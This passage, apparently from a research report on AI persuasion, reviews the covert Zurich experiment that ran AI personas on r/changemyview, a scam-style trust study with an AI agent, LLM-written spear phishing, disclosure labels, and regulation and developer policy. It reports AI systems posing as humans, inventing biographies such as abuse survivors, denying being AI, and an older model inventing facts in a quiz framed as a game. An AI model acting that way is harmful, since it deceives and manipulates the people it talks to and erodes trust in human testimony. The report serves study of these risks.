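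People were more cautious about spreading the theories than about believing them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in support of them by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theories raised it by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, and either increase could be due to chance.

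## Undisclosed AI personas on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike those in the quiz and conspiracy experiments, hadn't agreed to take part in research. The team posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum with about 3.8 million members, without telling the members or moderators. Members found out on April 26, 2025, when the moderators posted an announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

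People post an opinion on the forum and invite others to argue against it. The rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even in part, the poster awards it a public mark called a delta (∆). The AI accounts were therefore openly trying to persuade, while hiding that they were machines.

### How the comments were made

According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), the researchers first set up 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still post but nobody else saw their posts. The other 13 kept posting, and the moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments.

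The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. Software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
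- In the community condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it was posted after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The personalised condition tailored content to each user, though it drew on the user's writing style to build the profile. The profiling prompt instructed the model to look for clues such as regional slang and gendered language. It also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The community condition comes closest to style adaptation, since it was meant to match the forum's writing style and unwritten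 norms, according to the draft. But it adapted to the forum as a whole, so it used the same style with every poster.

### Did copying the community help?

The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. The last two columns compare each AI condition with individual members who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. "Experts" are those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

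| Who wrote the comments | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Regular members at or below this rate | Experts at or below this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Forum members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The model trained on the community's successful comments earned deltas about half as often as models given only the post. If the three groups had about 160 posts each, the true gap between these two conditions could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 percentage points. The data are therefore reasonable evidence that this kind of imitation didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. Giving the model personal data as well as the post raised the rate by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance but fits the small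 benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their much larger experiments.

However, the community condition didn't isolate style. Its replies all came from one fine-tuned model, while the other conditions drew on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so their tournaments had more varied drafts. Fine-tuning also teaches a model both what successful commenters argue and how they sound. If people on the forum cite less evidence than a language model normally does, a model trained to write like them would probably cite less too, and be less persuasive as a result. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Reddit comments.

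### Why the comparison with people is weak

By the draft's figures, AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as members' comments. But the random assignment covered only the three AI conditions. The 2.7% for people comes from members who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and it includes low-effort, one-line replies. The comparison with regular members and experts addresses part of this problem, but randomly assigning each post to an AI or a recruited human writer would have addressed much more of it.

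The success rate also depends on which posts are counted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, which is lower than any of the three rates in the draft. These totals probably include comments on posts that were later deleted and comments from shadow-banned accounts that no poster could see, so 7.7% likely understates persuasiveness. But the draft's rates cover only posts that stayed up, and those posters may have been more willing to engage and award deltas.

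The comments counted as human may also have involved AI. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes no other member was using AI to improve their arguments. Some members also asked whether all the posters were people. A bot that posted an opinion and then awarded a delta would have been counted as a person changing their mind.

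Even a delta from a real person shows only that someone publicly conceded a point, which is also considered polite on this forum. It doesn't show whether the person still agreed a month later. The posters had also invited people to argue with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants in which one chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla's chatbot concealed its aim rather than its identity, so the two experiments tested different kinds of deception. But the result suggests that the Reddit rates are a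 poor guide to how AI affects people who haven't invited an argument.

The team never published the study, and its draft is a short summary that no journal reviewed. The figures are preliminary, but the AI comments probably did do well on a forum where people reward good arguments.

### Invented lives

In many of the comments, the accounts claimed a personal background. One account wrote as a man who had been the victim of statutory rape at 15, and another as a Black man criticising the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counselor.

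*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release. A Llama model labeled each one. It found a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma, in 42.9% of comments, a claim to personal experience of any kind in 64.7%, and a reference to outside sources, such as laws or studies, in 74.8%. Formal credentials were rare (3.9%). The comments mostly disagreed with the poster, though nearly three-quarters also conceded something.

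According to earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed cite, most human counter-arguments on the forum claim no authority, and the rest rely more on experience than on outside sources. Those studies used other sets of comments, so differences in topic may explain some of the gap. Some labels could also be wrong, though the researchers checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

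An invented biography changes the content of a message by supplying evidence. If a shelter worker reports that a certain way of talking about men and women hurts abuse victims, readers have more reason to believe it than if a stranger gave the same opinion, and they have no practical way to check the biography. People can lie about themselves too, but a model can easily produce a fitting life story for every thread.

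Style made the stories more believable. The comment about statutory rape is rambling and hesitant, with a "lol" in the middle and a smiley at the end, like something a person might type late at night. The same story would have been easier to doubt in a default chatbot's tidy paragraphs. The Reddit comments therefore combined a human-sounding style with a false claim to experience, and an experiment would need to separate the two. The archive doesn't record which condition produced which comment, so it can't be used to separate them or to tell whether comments with invented biographies earned more deltas than comments without them.

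The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This fits the controlled tests in which models passed for human, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because members who suspected a bot may have kept quiet. The forum's Rule 3 seems to restrict such accusations, since the moderators had to explain that members could still discuss the fake accounts under their announcement. Reddit's own systems did much better, at least at first, catching 21 of the 34 accounts.

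### The dispute over ethics

The moderators objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI content, and said they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected to the profiling of individual members. According to their announcement, the university's ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the commission again. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

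Researchers who study online communities were just as critical. The Atlantic's headline quoted Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado rejects the idea that deceiving people without their consent is low-risk, and says the members' reactions show that it did harm. The Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but that consent underpins respect for persons and that researchers should involve the communities they study.

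The Zurich team replied that secrecy was necessary because people who know they are in a persuasion study may behave differently, and because a malicious actor wouldn't warn anyone. The team also argued that it had checked every comment, that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000, and that the findings could help platforms defend themselves. Replying to the moderators' complaint, the university agreed that the project gave important insights and that the risks were minimal.

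The researchers had some justification for keeping the posters unaware, because a warning on every comment would have made it impossible to test how people react to AI they don't recognise. But that doesn't explain why the team couldn't ask the moderators, who say they often help researchers who approach them first. The most likely reason is that the moderators would have refused. The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why the AI had to pose as rape survivors, since the researchers could have hidden the use of AI and still barred the models from inventing personal histories.

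As an alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That avoids experimenting on members, but it can't show whether a real poster would change their mind about something they care about.

The researchers described their work as approved, but the university said its ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't legally binding.

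### What happened afterwards

Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit also refined its automated detection tools. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. By the end of April 2025, the researchers had decided not to publish. They stayed anonymous, and one wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

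Covert experiments on Reddit have continued, though the later ones are milder than arguing with users while posing as an abuse survivor. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes accounts that gave awards to Reddit users. Some accounts disclosed that they were bots and others presented themselves as human, but the same software ran both. The researchers didn't ask for consent, and they planned to inform users through a public post after the study was published. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) treats the Zurich case as the start of an international debate, and notes that such studies now have to satisfy platform contracts, privacy law and new AI rules as well as research ethics.

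### Who was that?

The moderators published the names of the 13 surviving accounts and left the comments up so that members could read them in context. Members could then check whether they had argued with one of those accounts. But the list covers only the accounts that one team admitted to running, and other people may have run AI accounts without telling the moderators. A member whose mind was changed by a conversation on the forum can't be sure they were talking to a person.

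This matters more on r/changemyview than on a forum for tax advice, because much of what members exchange there is testimony. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and, if they didn't, whether the community could serve its purpose. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he had joined because it was "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", and that the experiment left him feeling violated. People who are telling the truth may also have to convince readers that they aren't bots, including the next man who writes that he was abused at 15.

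Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing for online mental health support, expected that if people knew such a tool was in use, they would begin to doubt every comment, including those written without it. *PeerPen* calls this an authorship spillover effect. Better writing wouldn't solve the problem, because the doubt comes from not knowing who wrote a comment. Requiring labels on AI comments would help only where the people running the accounts complied.

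One reader of Retraction Watch's report argued that the trust was misplaced to begin with. This is partly right, because any forum of anonymous accounts could already contain bots before the experiment, and members who are now more suspicious may have a more accurate sense of how much to trust what they read. But suspicion also does harm on a forum whose members come to be persuaded. Another reader wrote that they would stop changing their mind online if AI comments became common, since they had no reason to think an invented single parent reflected the lives of real ones. It is unknown how many members of r/changemyview reacted like that, because the evidence of lost trust is what individuals said in the days after the announcement.

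## Scam conversations and phishing messages written by language models

The Reddit accounts hid that they were machines but only tried to change readers' minds, while scammers hide who they are to get money. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks or months building an affectionate relationship by text message, then steers the victim into a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could build that kind of trust as well as a person.

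The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a member of the university's staff, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a person. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. Of the 32 people who started, 10 dropped out, leaving 22.

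The human partners had six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The two partners had similar personas and followed the same general plan for the week. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The volunteers then filled in questionnaires about both partners.

Participants trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). It also scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on how connected people felt to it (p = 0.020). Its higher scores on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online contacts (p = 0.085) could more easily be due to chance.

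The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app and the human partners persuaded 18%, or about ten people compared with four. With so few volunteers, the AI's true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 65%, and the human rate from 7% to 39%. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test. Because every volunteer received both requests, an exact test would find the difference significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's.

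The requests weren't identical either. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with a different reason for asking, so some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The AI and the human partners had also all introduced themselves as part of the study team, which made installing an app at their request much safer than installing one for a stranger.

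The trust results are therefore stronger evidence than the app results. They show that an AI can win more trust than university staff who chatted as part of their jobs. Real scam workers may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than they are.

### Persona, memory and tone over a long conversation

Language models should be well suited to long relationships by text. A scam worker may have dozens of conversations going at once and has to remember which victim has a sick mother and which likes hiking. Several workers may also share one persona, so its voice can change from one shift to the next. A model can use the same character description and notes for every reply, which helps it stay in character, recall details and keep a consistent tone. A steady character might also make the model more likeable, as it did for chatbots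 that shared their users' personalities.

The experiment didn't test any of these three advantages separately. The agent always had a persona, a memory of earlier days, an informal texting style and the ability to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. The human partners had similar personas, so a persona alone can't explain the AI's lead. To find out whether memory or tone mattered, the researchers would have had to remove one of them and leave the rest in place.

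Judging by the chats, the agent didn't need a perfect memory to gain trust. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, and people accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. Attention may have mattered more. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as "a very good listener". But people also write more to someone they already like, so the number of messages doesn't show what caused the trust.

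Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have noticed differences that they had no reason to act on until the researchers asked. They weren't looking for a machine, as judges in a Turing test are, and the agent denied being one when asked.

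### What people inside the industry describe

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mainly survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built relationships with them. They worked from scripts, and once a victim trusted them, they handed the conversation to a senior colleague who took the money.

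In interviews since late 2024, the researchers asked 34 of these people about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate messages, draft replies and rewrite text in a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because "you can ask it to use different emotional tones".

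Scammers therefore use language models to adapt their style, but a person usually still runs the conversation. The experiment compared a model with people working without one. For the scams the interviewees described, it would be more useful to compare the same workers with and without a model. A worker who can write fluent, affectionate Portuguese only with a model's help may gain far more from it than the experiment suggests.

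The interviewees knew of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the interviews can't show how common each practice is across the industry.

Company records support parts of their account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages and write to targets. It ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The scammers' messages suggest that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network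 that had automated more of the work. It posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined a chatbot with people using ChatGPT by hand.

### Phishing emails by AI and by experts

A phishing message is meant to trick someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Researchers can test both safely by sending links that only record the click. This measures what people do, though a theft would take several more steps after the click.

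Early results seemed to show AI catching up with experts. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes an experiment in which 37% of recipients clicked on emails by GPT-4, compared with 74% for emails that people had written using a set of rules for deception. A year later, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people to four kinds of email. The click rates were 12% for an ordinary spam message, 54% for both experts' emails and AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

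Each group had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The AI also had more information about each recipient. Its emails could mention a person's own projects, interests and collaborators, while the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, based on a few facts about the group. The tie therefore doesn't show that AI writes as persuasively as an expert who has the same information.

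Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) made that comparison fairer in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They ran their experiment as part of the regular security training at a German university with 7,741 employees. To write the personalised emails, a phishing researcher and AI models used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders. The researcher had seven minutes per person.

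| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the personalised AI emails, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI. Only 99 people received the human's personalised emails, but even the low end of the plausible range for the human's rate, about 17%, is well above the AI's rate. Czybik and colleagues picked these recipients at random from the employees with public information online, so differences between the recipients are unlikely to explain the gap.

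However, one specialist wrote all of these emails, and other people might do worse. The AI models were small enough for a criminal to run privately, and stronger models would probably close some of the gap. Click rates were lower than in the 2024 experiment partly because the university had warned its employees to expect phishing, while Heiding and colleagues had told participants to expect marketing emails.

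### Personal details or style?

Among employees with public information online, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and about 5% on the generic human one. The personalised AI emails did about one and a half to two times as well. The table seems to show a larger effect, with personal details making people two to three times as likely to click on an AI email, but the generic emails went mostly to employees with no public information online, who may differ from the rest in other ways.

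The emails without personal details give little sign that AI has a more persuasive style. The AI and human versions did about equally well, although one was a survey invitation and the other a password notice. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 university employees, also found that AI emails can be as effective as human ones, according to a summary by Czybik and colleagues.

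More information about the recipient didn't necessarily make the emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised AI emails, compared with more than 12% for those with short or medium profiles. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails. Their evidence is thin, since typical emails reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. People with long profiles may also be more used to unexpected invitations.

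Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, come closest to separating the effect of personal details from that of style. They showed 180 American workers emails written by GPT-4o that contained increasing amounts of information about their jobs. Participants knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each one. When the emails named only the workplace, participants said they would open the link in 32% of responses. This rose to 43% when the emails also included the person's name, role, a colleague and a shared project.

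GPT-4o chose the tone of each email itself, so the experiment didn't vary style on purpose, but participants' explanations allow a comparison between style and personal details. When participants mentioned personal details, they said that these made an email more convincing 67% of the time, compared with 47% for tone, formatting and other aspects of style. One participant found a casual tone convincing because it was "typical of our office", while flattery, stock phrases or a greeting too formal for their colleagues made others suspicious. Wrong details also made people suspicious, as when an email mentioned lesson plans to someone who didn't write any.

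Phishing emails seem to work better when they sound like the recipient's workplace, but the model had no samples of how people there wrote, so it could only guess at the style. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found that people were less suspicious of AI emails they considered more personalised (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails). None of these experiments sent the same details both in a style matched to the recipient and in an unmatched one, so the separate effect of style adaptation on phishing is still unknown.

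### More victims per attempt, or cheaper attempts?

AI can make fraud more profitable even if it deceives a smaller share of the people it contacts, because a scammer also has to pay for the attempts that fail:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

In the German experiment, a personalised AI email cost about $0.03 in searching and computing. With a click rate of 10.4%, that came to $0.29 per click. The human writer needed seven minutes per email and had a click rate of 24.2%, which came to 29 minutes per click. To match the AI on cost, a person would have to work for about 60 cents an hour. The AI was therefore far cheaper per click, even though the human's emails were more than twice as likely to get one. This leaves out the cost of building the system, which matters less the more emails it sends. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times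 as profitable when the audience is large.

The costs may be different for romance scams. A relationship that lasts for weeks takes hundreds of replies, and the model has to process the persona and some of the history for each one. This may be why the scam workers reported that forced labour was still cheaper, even though generating an email costs almost nothing. Falling AI prices would make cost less of an obstacle, even if the model became no more persuasive.

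Police agencies mostly describe AI as increasing the scale of scams. According to Europol's 2026 assessment, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*, criminals increasingly use generative AI to tailor scams and to automate fraud at greater speed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found criminals adding AI to their existing work to make it more efficient.

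INTERPOL (2026) says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but its announcement does not explain how the figure was calculated. Profit depends on how many people a gang contacts, what share of them pay, how much each one loses and what the operation costs. A gang that used AI to contact five times as many people could increase its profit by a similar amount even if its messages were no more convincing than before.

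## Labels, laws and developers' limits: whether they reach style adaptation

Most scammers will ignore any rule about AI persuasion, so safeguards mainly affect companies, campaigns and researchers who intend to comply. The simplest safeguard is a label that identifies the author as a machine.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment on AI-authorship labels, conducted with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Each participant read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

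Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose 0.1 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), and 1.0 point less than among those who saw the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). So the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the messages' effect by more than about a fifth compared with no label.

Among participants who saw the label, 95% correctly believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. So a label can largely prevent deception about identity even if it doesn't make the argument less persuasive.

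The messages relied on evidence, and none imitated its reader. Gallegos and colleagues think labels might do more against personal, human-sounding appeals. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which disclosing AI authorship made little difference to messages matched to the reader's personality.

Labels do reduce belief in some kinds of content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels lowered belief in the main claims of posts with AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph of a flood stops being evidence of the flood once viewers know that a program made it, but an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The Reddit comment from an invented shelter worker was more like the photograph, since its story counted as evidence only if the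 worker existed. A label would probably have weakened that comment more than it weakened the policy messages, though nobody has tested this.

The effect of some conversations may also depend on who people think is speaking. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 participants, in which a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more among people who thought it was human.

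### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

A label can also reveal the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chat with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade. Everyone knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Only the disclosure varied:

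| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned little from the plain label, since at least 98% in every group recognised they were talking to an AI. Revealing the aim and instructions halved the effect. It also led people to argue back more and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

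The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim, so much of its effect may have come from revealing that the chatbot was hiding something. A campaign that gave no such orders would have less to reveal. The disclosure also depends on the campaign telling the truth, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Milder disclosures have had less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an online shopping experiment, only 22.3% of the people a chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias, and labels modelled on existing e-commerce rules seemed insufficient. Most people kept the book they had chosen even after the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim.

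In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they remained about as convinced that they were in the right and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. A small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations is still possible.

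That chatbot matched people's stance rather than their style. No experiment has yet warned people that a chatbot is copying how they write. In the closest one, the heart-rate experiment, the disclosure lowered the chatbot's ratings but did not clearly reduce its influence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of these transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to mark AI-generated content, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that this extension doesn't apply to the chatbot disclosure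 requirement.

Article 50 matters most when an AI poses as a person. In the week-long trust experiment, the AI denied being an AI when volunteers asked, and a company offering such a service in the EU would break the rule. The rule matters much less when ChatGPT drifts toward its users' wording, because those users already know they are talking to an AI. It also would not slow a chatbot down or shorten its replies, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes much of AI's lead over debaters to speed and length.

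The law firm Ropes & Gray counts four obligations in Article 50, one of which covers emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so anyone deploying a chatbot that infers users' moods from their heart rates would have to inform them. A chatbot that infers moods from users' words alone falls outside that duty, even if it adapts its tone just as closely.

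Article 5 bans certain practices outright, including some kinds of manipulation. That ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the amendments didn't weaken it. (They add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026.) For a manipulative technique to be illegal, all of these conditions must hold:

| Condition | Chatbot that silently mirrors a user's wording | Fake companion that leads a user into investment fraud |
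|---|---|---|
| The technique works beyond the person's awareness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Arguable | Yes |
| It aims to distort the person's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Probably not | Yes |
| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | No good evidence | Yes |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Usually not | Yes |

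Whether mirroring works beyond a person's awareness is debatable. A user can read every word of a reply and still not notice that it uses pronouns as often as they do. A court might decide that nothing is hidden, because all the words are on the screen, or that the pattern is hidden, because almost nobody can see it. A model that drifts toward its user's style by predicting likely words has no manipulative purpose, so its provider would be at risk only if the court decided the pattern was hidden.

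Even then, silent mirroring would probably be legal, because it leaves the facts in the message unchanged and no experiment has established that matching a person's style by itself changes their decisions. The fraud in the right-hand column meets the conditions because it involves lies about the companion and the investment. If the companion also copied the victim's way of texting, that might help show how the deception worked, but the case wouldn't depend on it.

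Another part of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. If a lending app matched the anxious tone of someone in debt while urging them to take another costly loan, the choice of target and the loan itself would matter far more to the case than the tone.

### Companion chatbots in China and California

China regulates AI services that build emotional relationships with users. Five government agencies jointly issued the rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the rules limit how the models may behave and hold providers liable. The final version excludes customer service bots and productivity tools, according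 to the company Tech Jacks Solutions.

Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Article 19 requires them to give users an easy way to leave the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

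California's Senate Bill 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, relies more on notices. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it isn't one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law also requires a procedure for handling talk of suicide. The law's basic notice resembles the plainest banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, which had no detectable effect.

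A commercial version of Kagami, the companion that matched its users' function words, would probably fall under both sets of rules. The Harborview budget assistant would probably fall under neither, although it changed people's opinions and Kagami wasn't meant to. China's approach has one advantage for regulating style. An assessment before launch could examine how a companion adapts to a lonely user over several weeks, which an on-screen notice can't reveal.

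### How developers limit persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a possible source of severe harm, alongside dangers such as biological weapons. It dropped the category from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how it prepares for dangerous capabilities, and now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026, after one of its models neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

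The rules for model behaviour are more relevant to style. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates the latest update of the Model Spec to October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reports that the update leaves these basic commitments unchanged but adds several pages on how the model should use what it knows about a user, often without drawing attention to it.

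In one example in the update, a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The approved answer gives the views of both supporters and critics, while the rejected one quietly adopts a partisan slant. OpenAI's rules therefore let the model silently adapt to the user, but not silently change the substance to suit their politics. This is close to the distinction between style adaptation and stance matching, though word choice alone can give an answer a partisan tone.

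Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a potentially severe risk, and its Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for it. As quoted by Winsome Marketing, the threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Mirroring a listener's style would count only as part of a model's overall ability to manipulate. The measured effects of style are far too small to reach the threshold alone.

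Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to adapt its tone to the setting. It prohibits Claude from using persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It also treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

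These policies could stop a model from impersonating someone's old friend, but how well they work depends on the training and monitoring used to enforce them. In the quiz experiment, an older Claude model invented facts once the researchers described the task as a game. A company also cannot easily enforce its rules on open models that people run themselves.

### Should chatbots sound less human?

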